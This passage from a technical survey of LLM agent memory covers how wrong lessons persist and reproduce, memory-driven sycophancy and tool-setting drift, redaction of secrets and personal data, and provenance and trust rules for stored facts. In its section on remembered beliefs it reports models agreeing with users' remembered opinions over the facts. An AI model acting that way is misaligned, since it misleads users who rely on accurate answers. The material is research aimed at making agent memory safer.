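- how probable the model found the false answer compared with the true one.

They calculated the last of these from the probabilities $P$ that the model assigns to each answer, given the question and the memory, with $|a|$ standing for the number of tokens in an answer:

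$$Y_P = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{\ln P(a_{\text{false}})}{|a_{\text{false}}|} - \frac{\ln P(a_{\text{true}})}{|a_{\text{true}}|}\right)$$

A positive value, measured in bits per token, means the model leans towards the false answer. It can reveal a leaning that never shows up in what the assistant writes.

At the next turn, ordinary replies from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, showed the error 58 percentage points more often than in the error-free runs. By the twelfth turn, the difference was only 4 points. Answers to direct questions showed the error far more often at first (94 points), and it lasted longer both in those answers and in the memory itself. Someone who watched only the ordinary replies would conclude too early that the error was gone.

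How long the error stayed in memory depended on how the program stored it. When the program rewrote one running summary after every turn, the error gradually dropped out. When it kept each exchange as a separate entry, nothing overwrote the error, so it stayed for the whole conversation. Repeated rewriting can therefore gradually remove bad lessons as well as good ones.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a single repair just before the third turn after the error. Restoring the clean conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining error, restoring the clean memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. These are best cases, because the repair copied in the state of a parallel conversation in which the error had never happened, which isn't available in real use. They also kept only conversations in which the error had reached the memory (125 of the 144 for Qwen), which favours the memory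 route. The errors were facts about a user rather than lessons from runs, and the models were small. Still, repairing only the memory left a second copy of the error in the conversation.

### Why deleting the lesson may not be enough

An agent's trajectories can hold a second copy of a lesson in the same way. Suppose the agent has gone to the café on eleven Fridays because of the bakery lesson, and the program has saved each trajectory as a success. Then a colleague spots the lesson and deletes it.

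Deleting the lesson leaves the eleven trajectories in place. The next time the program prompts a model to draw lessons from recent runs, those runs include eleven successful Friday lunches from the café and none from the bakery. The model writes a new lesson, "On Fridays, order from the café." The deleted lesson was not in the model's input, but the agent will still avoid the bakery as before. Any other lessons the model had already written from those trajectories also remain.

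Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They distinguish it from error propagation, in which the agent keeps reusing the same faulty entry. They also break the risk down for a single occasion on which the program writes a new lesson:

$$\Pr(\text{the error returns to the store}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the program draws on a run in which the agent had a faulty lesson in its input, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and $\eta$ is the chance that the store accepts it. Deleting the old lesson keeps it out of future runs, but the past runs remain, so $q$ stays above zero as long as the program can draw on them. The program could bring $q$ to zero by skipping every run that had a faulty lesson in its input, but it would need a record of what the agent read in each run.

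The evidence that this happens in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, lessons descended from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

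But a lesson and its descendants may all be flagged only because the agent retrieves them on the same hard tasks. The paper gives no group sizes for this comparison and states that the result doesn't establish a causal effect. I think the mechanism is probably real because it requires so few assumptions, but nobody has yet measured how often it operates.

### Writing a lesson for one task and throwing it away

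Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Anti-Persistence, that stores no lessons. The program keeps trajectories and their outcomes. Before each task, it retrieves similar ones and either gives them to the agent directly or has a model turn them into advice for that task alone. The advice can be a pattern of actions or an overall plan, both drawn from successes, or a set of warnings drawn from failures. In the paper's constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg. The model writes a warning to pick up the object before heating it, because the agent in an earlier run had failed to do so with a tomato. The program discards the advice when the run ends.

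To choose between these options, the program looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each option $\mu$ as

$$\hat r_\mu + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks it looked up, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used that option, and $\hat r_\mu$ is the average result, less a small charge for any extra model call. The second term favours options that the agent has rarely tried.

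The tests covered three open-weight models on three benchmarks, ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science tasks). Each agent practised on 500 runs and then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents with Anti-Persistence completed 59.9% of the tasks. Agents with stored trajectories completed 53.5%, but adding stored lessons lowered that to 49.3%. Agents with only stored lessons completed 49.0%.

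Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its trajectories, so its 6.4-point lead over stored trajectories doesn't isolate the value of discarding lessons. A closer measure is the comparison between two versions that both wrote advice for the current task. In one, the program then discarded the advice, and in the other it stored the advice for later retrieval.

| Model and benchmark | Discarded (%) | Stored (%) |
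|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding gave better results every time, but the large gains were all with Llama-4-Scout, the weaker of the two models. That fits IBM's finding that a weak model performs badly with a full store.

Anti-Persistence used slightly fewer model calls than the alternatives, even though it writes fresh advice. It averaged about 9.3 calls per task, against 9.5 for stored trajectories, because it often skipped the writing step and some of its runs were shorter. The difference is too small to matter much.

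A lesson's effect depends on its content as well as how long it lasts. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong lessons, it completed about one task fewer than with no lessons and about six fewer than with correct ones. Checking lessons before storing them gave mixed results. GPT-5.5's review of each new lesson raised the ordinary lesson store's score on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%.

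Discarding lessons also has drawbacks. The agent loses reliable knowledge and has to work it out again. People lose the short, readable entries they could have corrected, and the store fills with raw trajectories, which contain more private detail than lessons do. Errors can still pass from one run to the next through those trajectories. The IBM results also count against discarding lessons, since DeepSeek did best with its full store of them.

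### Remembered beliefs that outweigh the facts

A memory can also accurately record what a user said and still lead the agent to a wrong answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, and memory allows an opinion from one conversation to influence another, even if the user doesn't repeat it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Months later the user asks a neutral question about it, the program retrieves the remark, and the agent treats the remark as evidence.

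The benchmark has five kinds of task. Three test whether the agent can avoid using a memory to settle a matter of fact, applying it beyond its proper scope, or trusting it over verified evidence. In the other two, the agent should use the memory, either to pick the current version of a changed preference or to tailor its advice to the user.

On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly without memory and between 56.3% and 63.4% with each of seven memory systems. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% to between 26% and 36%.

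Better retrieval wouldn't solve this. With three of the memory systems, 61–62% of Qwen3-8B's errors came after the program had retrieved the relevant memory. In tests of changed preferences with the memory system Mem0, Qwen3-8B answered 53.1% of the questions correctly when the program retrieved only the new preference, and 26.4% when it retrieved both the new and the old. A store that keeps old versions as history therefore needs to keep them out of the model's input, or at least mark them clearly.

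Xiang and colleagues tested two simple remedies on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Warning the model to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence, when the full conversation was in the model's input, but it cut accuracy on personal advice by 13 to 21 points across the settings. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points on average. The researchers attribute this to the question reinforcing an answer that memory has already shaped. Models may also abandon correct answers when challenged, which would explain the especially large drops on personal advice, where the memory was valid.

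### Preferences that change tool settings

A user can read an agent's answer in a conversation and object to it, but often never sees the parameters the agent sets when it calls a tool, such as a payment service or a database. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether memories of a user's private life change those parameters in work tasks. In one of their examples, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. When it has to merge a large product catalogue, it sets the tool's validation mode to "quick", although the job calls for "comprehensive".

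Their benchmark, MemDrift, has 105 such scenarios. They cover five traits, including impatience, thrift and comfort with risk, in seven professional fields. For each scenario the team counted the share of critical parameters that moved to a worse value than the agent chose without memory. Calling this share $r_b$ for memories that express the trait and $r_n$ for equally detailed memories that don't, they defined drift as

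$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Across eight models, $r_b$ ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 and $r_n$ from 0.05 to 0.12. The models drifted even when each memory stated its personal setting in full. They also drifted with three memory frameworks, which often removed that setting when they stored a preference. A note about skimming novels can then become a general preference for speed, so the memory is already too broad when the agent retrieves it.

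These figures measure how susceptible the models are, not how often drift happens. A language model wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's options. When the team swapped the memories between scenarios so that no words matched, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

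Real tools have similar parameters. The team scanned 6,062 tools from a public registry and flagged 608 as vulnerable. They then tried to induce drift in copies of 100 tools, and succeeded with 42 of the 50 flagged tools and 3 of the 50 unflagged ones. In one case the agent set a new software project to "public" when it should have been private, which would have exposed code covered by American health-privacy law.

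Instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its $r_b$ from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 measured with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues also had a separate model remove irrelevant memories before the agent read them. This filter caught every biased memory in MemDrift, where the memories have nothing to do with the task. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of those cases, the agent is planning meals for a user who follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his arguments against eating animals. The memory doesn't mention food, so recognizing its relevance requires knowing who Singer is.

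## Removing private details before a lesson is stored

Even an accurate lesson can contain a password, a client's name or a colleague's diagnosis. Such details reach the memory store because the program running an agent saves every command, file and error message in the trajectory, including material the user never typed. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lists a computer's running programs while looking for a bug. The command that started one of them contains an access key for a cloud service, so the key appears in the list. From then on, the agent's program sends the key to the model's provider with every turn.

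A leaked file path can reveal as much as a leaked key. Xia and Park give the example /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf, which reveals a user, an organisation and Bob's probable layoff. They therefore treat secrets that give access to a system separately from details that identify a person, company or project. Software that looks for one kind can easily miss the other.

Agents also repeat what they read. *Soei* (2026) reports that 16 of 45 sessions from five months of one developer's work with agents contained strings that looked like credentials. Of the 1,326 records with such strings, only 44 were prompts written by a person, while 654 were the agent's own messages and 628 were arguments it passed to tools. Many may be false alarms, since only 208 were high-confidence matches, and those came from five different access tokens.

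A single session exposes a private detail to the model's provider, which may keep logs. A memory store keeps the detail until someone removes it, and each retrieval sends it to a model again. If a team shares the store, a key from one person's run can appear in a colleague's session months later. A model may also copy the detail into a lesson, where it remains even after someone deletes the original trajectory. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that extracted private data from agent memory with success rates of up to 75%.

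### Where redaction can happen

Redaction protects the most when it happens on the user's machine, before the agent's model reads the text. SlotGuard sits between the agent's program and a hosted model. It replaces sensitive values before the transcript leaves the machine and puts the real ones back when the agent runs a command locally. The provider receives only the replacements, as does any hosted store that is sent the same transcript. The user's machine still holds the originals and a table matching each one to its replacement, and that table also needs protecting.

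If the agent runs on a hosted model and the program redacts the trajectory only after the run, the provider has already received everything in it. Redaction at that point can still keep private details out of the store and away from its readers.

Other services redact text when it arrives. Hindsight's *Redaction* describes how the memory service replaces secrets before storing text, then extracts facts from the redacted version. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes similar treatment for the agent records that LangWatch collects for monitoring. In both cases the original has left the user's machine, so the user has to trust the operator with the unredacted text. The agent's model provider may have seen it too. LangWatch also has a command for sending problem reports that redacts them on the user's machine and can show the user exactly what would be sent.

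The third option is to redact text just before it goes to the model. Condukt, a library for building agents, masks user input and tool results before sending them to the provider, but it keeps the original messages in the session's history, where anyone with access can read them. If a developer writes lessons from that history, the masking does not protect the memory store. The one exception is that, before saving tool results, Condukt removes any secrets that the developer has configured for the session.

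A product can redact data on one route but not on another. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction* describes one feature that cleans records before an application sends them to Grafana's monitoring service, and a separate one that cleans requests before they reach the model. Turning on the first does not clean requests to the model. By default, the first also does not scan users' messages, so a password that someone types into a chat will reach the monitoring service. The documentation describes the model's replies as scanned in one place and unscanned in another.

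### Finding the details

Many access keys have a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix followed by random characters, so a program can find them quickly and predictably with fixed patterns. Hindsight's basic plan uses 44 patterns, but only the two for credit cards and US Social Security numbers concern personal data. Patterns also can't recognise a password that someone mentions in an ordinary sentence. Hindsight's more expensive plan adds a language model to look for such passwords, and it decodes text in base64, a common encoding that hides a key's usual format. *PlanTwin* (2026) notes that even tools combining patterns with name detection often miss identifiers specific to one field and secrets inside code or configuration files.

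Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching can miss them. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested redaction on 100 invented résumés, each with nine private details to remove. Pattern matching, plus a rule that removed the applicant's already known name, caught 800 of the 900 details. The 100 it missed were all names of referees. Three designs that added a model trained to recognize names caught all 900. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, while the language model call that followed took about nine seconds, so removing names can add little delay.

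The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the designs would work on agent trajectories. The résumés were short, shared one layout and contained only five referees' names in total. Yashwant and colleagues expect the designs to miss some private details in real text. One of the designs that scored perfectly used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines patterns with a language-processing model. *PIIBench* (2026) reports a recall of 13% for Presidio on a mixture of public datasets.

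Recall is the share of private details that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that really are private. Low recall leaks details, while low precision removes text that the agent may need. These are some recent measurements:

| Detector | Text | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Mixture of public datasets | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic personal data | 86.2 | 84.9 |
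| Privacy Filter | Medical text | 32.4 | 81.8 |
| Privacy Filter | Financial text | 63.8 | 49.0 |
| GLiNER2-PII | Medical text | 35.5 | 68.1 |
| GLiNER2-PII | Legal text | 35.4 | 72.2 |
| MemPrivacy, largest model | Chats dense with private details | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| MemPrivacy, largest model | More typical chats | 94.5 | 95.1 |

The figures for Privacy Filter, a detector that OpenAI released in April 2026, come from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), which tested it on 32 datasets. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, and Chen and colleagues each tested their own model. All these detectors are small enough to run outside the cloud.

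The rows aren't directly comparable. All the scores except MemPrivacy's require the detector to mark exactly the right characters, so a detector that removes a surname but leaves the title "Dr" can count as having failed. These scores therefore understate how well detectors hide private details. MemPrivacy's scores give partial credit for the text, its type and its level of sensitivity, so a recall of 87% doesn't mean that the model found 87% of the details. The model was also trained on data from the same invented dataset as the first of its two tests, though from different users.

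The share of private details a detector catches, called recall, depends on the text as much as on the detector. Uppala found that Privacy Filter caught 82% of the private details in medical text, but Zaratiana and colleagues measured 67% on a smaller sample from the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured 34% on the dense chats, half of which were in Chinese. Privacy Filter detects emails and phone numbers better than names and addresses. On a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.40 for people's names in general English text and below 0.04 in Farsi and Ukrainian.

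Larger models find more private details. On the most sensitive data in *REDACT* (2026), GPT-4.1 had a recall of 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 77%, compared with 7% for Presidio. Presidio also missed nearly every partial or disguised detail. But the larger models run in the cloud, so using them means sending the private details there.

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold can raise recall but also cause more false alarms. *Hardening x402* (2026) points out that Presidio's confidence scores are rough weights rather than probabilities. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the detector is right nine times out of ten.

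### Why 98% recall isn't enough

Suppose a detector has a recall of 98%, better than any figure in the table, and a store receives 50 different secrets. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If a text contains 50 secrets, a detector with 98% recall misses one on average. To bring the chance of any leak below 1%, the detector would need a recall of about 99.98%. With the 72% recall that GLiNER2-PII has on legal text, 14 of the 50 secrets would get through on average.

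Misses are rarely independent. A pattern that doesn't recognise a company's own type of key will probably miss every key of that type. This makes a completely clean store somewhat more likely than the formula implies, but leaks tend to be larger when they occur. For the same reason, it makes sense to count distinct secrets rather than appearances. In *Soei*, five tokens accounted for all 208 high-confidence matches.

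### Replacing details without breaking the task

After the detector finds a detail, the program replaces it. A typed placeholder hides the value but still shows what kind of detail it was, while a row of asterisks hides both. In an example from *PAAC* (2026), a user asks how much money will be left after the rent. The hosted model receives only the labels BALANCE and RENT, and outputs an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE. The user's device then fills in the amounts and calculates the answer.

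Chen and colleagues measured the difference on three memory systems, which answered questions about users from stored conversations. The same model found the private details each time, and only the replacements varied. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Memory system | No redaction | Asterisks | Numbered placeholders without a type | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
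| Mem0 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| Memobase | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 37.9 |

Asterisks did so badly partly because nothing could turn them back into the original values. When asked for a masked phone number, the system could not answer. With typed placeholders, the user's device restored the number after the reply came back.

Good placeholders can't make up for poor detection of private details. When GPT-5.2 replaced MemPrivacy's own model for detecting what to hide, accuracy on Mem0 fell to 32.2%, even though the placeholders were still labeled by type.

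Agents that run commands need more than a label in place of a private detail. Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks. GPT-5.4 completed all of them with the raw transcript, 20.5% with ordinary typed placeholders, and 2.5% with generic redaction. When a path is replaced with PATH, the model can no longer see which folder the file is in or what type of file it is. A key replaced with API_KEY can look like a setting that someone forgot to fill in.

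SlotGuard keeps the format of the details it redacts. It hides the sensitive parts of a file path but leaves the file type and harmless folder names, and it replaces a key with an invented one of the same form. With these replacements, GPT-5.4 completed 98% of the tasks, and the other three models completed between 89.5% and 100%. The tasks seem designed to depend on cues like file types and key formats, so generic redaction would probably do less damage in work that doesn't involve files and commands.

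The same person or file should also keep the same placeholder throughout, or the model loses track of who did what. SlotGuard computes an identifier for each sensitive value $v$ other than a secret:

$$u_s(v) = \text{HMAC}_{k_s}(\tau(v) \parallel v)$$

Here $\tau(v)$ is the type of the value, the two bars join it to the value, and HMAC is a standard function that scrambles the result using a secret key $k_s$. Each session gets a new key, so a name keeps the same identifier throughout one session but has a different one in the next. Without the key, nobody can feasibly work backwards from the identifier to the name.

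This protects users against someone matching records across sessions, but it also means that a placeholder in a stored lesson refers to nothing in later sessions. MemPrivacy avoids the problem by keeping its table of originals and placeholders on the user's device across sessions, so this sensitive file has to be kept for as long as the memory is.

Yashwant and colleagues give each distinct string its own number, so one person can get two labels. In a résumé, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes PERSON_1 and "Andre" on its own becomes PERSON_2, which could lead the model to treat them as two people. SlotGuard tries to link different forms of a value, which also catches secrets that appear in pieces or inside other text. Without this linking, 23.5% of the 852 credentials that Xia and Park planted still leaked, compared with none when it was used.

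### One run, line by line

In another invented run, the office assistant orders lunch from a caterer, which refuses the order. The left column shows part of the trajectory and the lesson a model might write from it. The right column shows the same lines after redaction with consistent typed placeholders and a false key.

| Original | Redacted |
|---|---|
| Request: 12 lunches for tomorrow. Dana Whitlock has coeliac disease. | Request: 12 lunches for tomorrow. PERSON_1 has HEALTH_1. |
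| Opened /Users/priya/harlow-merger/lunch.txt | Opened FOLDER_1/lunch.txt |
| File: Deliver to 14 Canal Street. Call Dana on 555-0142. | File: Deliver to ADDRESS_1. Call PERSON_1 on PHONE_1. |
| Ran: order --meals 12 --gluten-free 1 --key ck_live_8fT2 | Ran: order --meals 12 --gluten-free 1 --key ck_live_Zr5q |
| Reply: Refused. Gluten-free meals need 48 hours' notice. | Reply: Refused. Gluten-free meals need 48 hours' notice. |
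| Lesson: Dana Whitlock has coeliac disease, so order her lunch 48 hours ahead with key ck_live_8fT2. | Lesson: PERSON_1 has HEALTH_1, so order her lunch 48 hours ahead with key ck_live_Zr5q. |

In the first line, a trained detector has to find the name and the illness, because neither has a fixed format. In the second line, only the folder name in the path looks sensitive, because it reveals that the company is working on a merger. The third line uses only Dana's first name, and the program has to recognise her as the same person. A pattern can find the key in the fourth line. The caterer's reply contains nothing private and should stay unchanged.

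The redacted lesson is safer than the original but not much use. It contains a false key, and another user's agent can't tell who PERSON_1 is or what HEALTH_1 has to do with the delay. A better method is to rewrite the lesson so that it needs no private detail: "Order gluten-free meals from this caterer at least 48 hours ahead." This version applies to anyone who needs such a meal and doesn't depend on a table of placeholders. The agent can get the key from the program's settings when it places the order.

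MIXUA, a memory system described in *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Anti-Persistence), splits each trajectory into a reusable part and a protected part, and gives each to a separate writer. Lessons from the reusable part can go to everyone, but lessons from the protected part can go only into the memory of the user they came from. The program enforces this by tracking which part each lesson came from, so it doesn't rely on the writers to label their lessons correctly.

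To test for leaks, Wang and colleagues planted invented private facts in files where agents might come across them. Three of the four versions of MIXUA never put these facts where other users could read them. The fourth did in 4 of about 18,000 checks, or 0.02%. But the agents opened a planted file in only 11–26% of their attempts, so many of the checks may have been for facts that no agent had read. Users' preferences about documents leaked more often, in 0.9–4.8% of checks.

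The study also roughly measured how much withholding private material from the writer reduces the benefit of memory. With a single store shared by everyone, memory raised the agents' success rate by 11.5 percentage points when the writer saw only the reusable part of each trajectory, and by 13.2 points when it saw both parts. The loss is modest and not much larger than the variation between runs. The writer was Claude Opus 5, a hosted model, so this arrangement protects users from each other but not from the model's provider. Keeping details from the provider as well would still require redaction on the user's machine.

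### Limits of redaction

The redacted trajectory above still reveals that one of the twelve lunches had to be gluten-free. Even if a detector scored 100% on this trajectory, Dana's colleagues would know that the lunch was hers and could then work out roughly what HEALTH_1 stands for. Xia and Park warn that file types, repeated mentions and surrounding text can all give away information after the values themselves have been removed.

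People also disagree about what counts as private. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may not be harmless in a medical record. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled some details in 200 documents as always private and others as private depending on context. When 85 people judged a sample, they agreed with 89.4% of the "always private" labels but only 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. A detector's recall on context-dependent details therefore partly measures how often its output matches the labellers' opinions. MemPrivacy leaves some of the decision to users, who can choose to hide only passwords and keys, or also health and financial records, or anything that could identify them.

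Redacting too much can make a lesson wrong. Suppose the redactor treats "gluten-free" as medical information and removes it from the caterer's reply. The model then reads that some kind of meal needs 48 hours' notice, and may well write, "Order from this caterer at least 48 hours ahead." The notice is only required for gluten-free meals, so an agent following this lesson will turn down the caterer for ordinary lunches that could have arrived the next day.

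Mistakes of this kind are common. Uppala found that in most types of text with personal data, roughly half or more of what Privacy Filter flagged was wrong under strict matching. In Yashwant and colleagues' tests, the name detector mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" (a tool for moving goods) for a person until they added a list of words to ignore. Whoever writes such a list for each kind of work needs to know which terms the lessons depend on. LangWatch treats hiding too much as seriously as a leak, and leaves ordinary identifiers readable.

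A change to the redaction rules may not affect entries that are already stored. In Hindsight, a new rule applies only to new entries. Someone who discovers that the detector has been missing a type of key therefore has to scan the old entries separately, including lessons that a model wrote from them. Condukt applies new rules to old messages when it sends them to the model, which requires keeping the originals. It reruns its redactor over the whole session history before every call.

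Keeping the originals also lets a person later check a lesson against the run it came from, or restore a condition that the redactor removed by mistake. Discarding them protects privacy better, but then such mistakes can't be undone. Grafana, for example, keeps no record of what its placeholders replaced.

Removing a key that has already reached a store or a provider doesn't undo the exposure, because copies may survive in logs or other records. *Soei* therefore calls for the developer to replace the exposed credentials before anyone uses the session records more widely. Dana can't replace her diagnosis, so redaction has to catch details like hers before the record leaves the machine.

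## Recording where a lesson came from

A source record kept with the bakery lesson helps anyone who doubts the lesson find out why the agent saved it. The wording alone isn't enough, because "The bakery takes no orders on Fridays" would read the same whether the baker had said so or the agent had guessed.

### What the record holds

Here is what a good record for the bakery lesson might contain.

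| Field | Question it answers when the lesson fails | Bakery lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Who or what wrote this? | The agent's model |
| Source run | Where is the original evidence? | The first Friday lunch order |
| Time | Was the day unusual, or has anything changed since? | 3 April 2026 |
| Outcome | How did the run end, and who judged it? | Lunch came late; a colleague complained |
| Evidence | Which observations support the lesson? | Two identical error messages, minutes apart |
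| Scope | Which cases did the evidence cover? | One bakery, one order for twelve, one Friday |
| Later edits | Has anyone reworded or merged it? | No |

The time field points to the likely mistake, because 3 April 2026 was Good Friday. The evidence field also shows that the agent never saw a message about Fridays in general.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, recommend a similar list after reviewing 71 works on tracing what agents do. (They are a different group from those behind Anti-Persistence and MIXUA.) Their list adds a confidence level and the operation that produced the item, such as summarising, but leaves out the outcome and scope, which matter more for lessons than for plain facts.

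They also distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it. The bakery lesson influences every Friday order but isn't evidence for any of them. To trace influence, the program also has to record which task read the lesson each time it was retrieved and what the agent then did. Someone who finds a bad lesson can use those records to find the orders it affected.

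The evidence field can also reduce repeated checking. An agent may store a verdict, such as a note that something passed a check, and a change elsewhere can make that verdict invalid. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), the program records the reasons for each verdict and consults them later. This was nearly as safe as checking everything again and took 37% fewer verification calls in the main test. The method works only to the extent that the program records those reasons.

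Memory products differ in how much source information they keep. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), Hindsight links each fact to its source, Mem0 loses the source when it updates a fact, and Memobase deletes its sources. That paper promotes a competing design, so the comparison deserves some caution. In the survey, Wang and colleagues rated seven memory systems and found that none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence. They had no independent second rater.

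A source record is also easy to damage. IBM's merging step once deleted fields from its lessons while leaving their text unchanged. The record also needs redacting as carefully as the lesson, because a file path in the evidence field can reveal a corporate merger.

### Four kinds of origin

A claim can enter memory because a user said it, a tool returned it, a document stated it, or the model inferred it. Each source can be wrong in a different way. Users misremember, documents go out of date, and a tool reports what it found at one moment, possibly on the wrong machine. An inference can be wrong even when everything the model read was right, as with the bakery. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent should treat its own observations differently from claims reported by an untrusted agent.

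These are easy to tell apart in the trajectory, because the program has a record of which text came from the user and which from a tool. This distinction tends to disappear when a model rewrites the trajectory as a memory. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning." The memory program stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." A later step reads this and gives Alice access that she never had. The rewrite dropped the words "someone said", but a check for invented facts would find nothing wrong, because the claim about a promotion was in the source.

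In an earlier paper, *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), he tested several stores with remarks of this kind. Mem0 and LangMem, which use a model to extract facts, turned all five phrasings he tried into unhedged statements with dates attached. A store that kept each message word for word kept the hedge. Zep, a graph store, stored no unhedged fact from "probably an admin", but it turned "rumor has it" into an unhedged statement in 11 of 12 cases.

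This can do harm even without an attacker. In one set of tests, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both extraction products kept the unqualified statement that she was an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

### Why a label in the text is not enough

Keeping the source in the wording of the memory did little to prevent errors in Kwon's test of five models, which had to grant access, refuse it, or pass the decision to a person. All five wrongly granted 81% of requests when the memory was a flat statement that Alice was an administrator, and the same share when the claim was attributed to a forged "system of record". Attributing it to a user made a real difference for only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which still wrongly granted 47%.

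The models responded to how confident the sentence sounded. With "probably", wrong grants fell to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models.

Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident memory didn't reliably help either. With memories from Mem0, the agents still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests. When explicitly told not to trust the memory, the agents stopped wrongly granting requests, but only because they passed every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct.

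Two remedies did better. When Kwon told the extraction model to keep the speaker's tentative wording, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%. When the agent could also look Alice up in an authoritative directory, all three models he tried decided every case correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so this result doesn't show what happens when the second source is out of date as well.

A single researcher constructed these scenarios, and the problem is probably much rarer in some settings than in others. In a set of stored memories that Kwon labelled for *FACTWASH*, lost hedges and attributions made up 55% of the bad entries from conversations full of hearsay, but 7% of those from business email.

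FACTWASH is a program that compares each new memory with its source before storing it. It uses word lists, which found 94% of negations in text written by other people but only 49% of attributions, because English has so many ways to attribute a statement to someone else. Asking a model about one sentence at a time found 15 percentage points more attributions on a smaller sample. On real memories, about one warning in four was a false alarm.

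A program can also record a lesson's source in a separate field and use that field to determine what the model can read, instead of leaving the decision to the model.

### LEDGER: the model proposes and fixed rules decide

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents built on this principle. A language model reads each session and proposes facts. Ordinary code then determines which value is current, which source takes precedence when sources conflict, and what to erase.

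The store consists of slots, each for one property of one thing, such as the database the payments service uses. Each value a slot has held is an entry with a start time, an end time, the kind of source, and the identifiers of every message or other event that contained the value.

The program rejects a proposed fact if its value doesn't appear in the text of the event the model cites. This check catches invented values, but it would accept "PostgreSQL 12" from the message "we don't use PostgreSQL 12".

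Each source has one of three trust levels.

| Trust | Source | May fill an empty slot | May replace a different value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | User message, tool result, code change | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Document | Yes | Only if the current value has trust 2 or lower |
| 1 | The agent's own messages and tool calls | No | No |

Five rules assign a trust level in every case. A tool call gets low trust and a tool result gets high trust, because the call shows only what the agent intended, while the result shows what happened.

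| Rule | When it applies | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce | The slot is empty and the source has trust 2 or 3 | Opens an entry |
| Hold | The slot is empty and the source has trust 1 | Keeps the value as unconfirmed and out of retrieval |
| Restate | The value matches the current one | Adds the event as a further source and keeps the higher trust level |
| Supersede | The value differs and the source is at least as trusted as the current entry | Closes the old entry and opens a new one |
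| Dispute | The value differs and the source is less trusted | Keeps the value for audit and never retrieves it |

If a trusted source later states a value that the program is holding, the value becomes an entry from that time on. If the trusted source states a different value, the held value becomes a dispute.

Islam and colleagues trace the rules through one slot, the payments service's database:

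| Day | Source | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce: version 14 is current |
| 3 | README file | Postgres 12 | Dispute: version 14 stays current |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate: the entry gains a second source |
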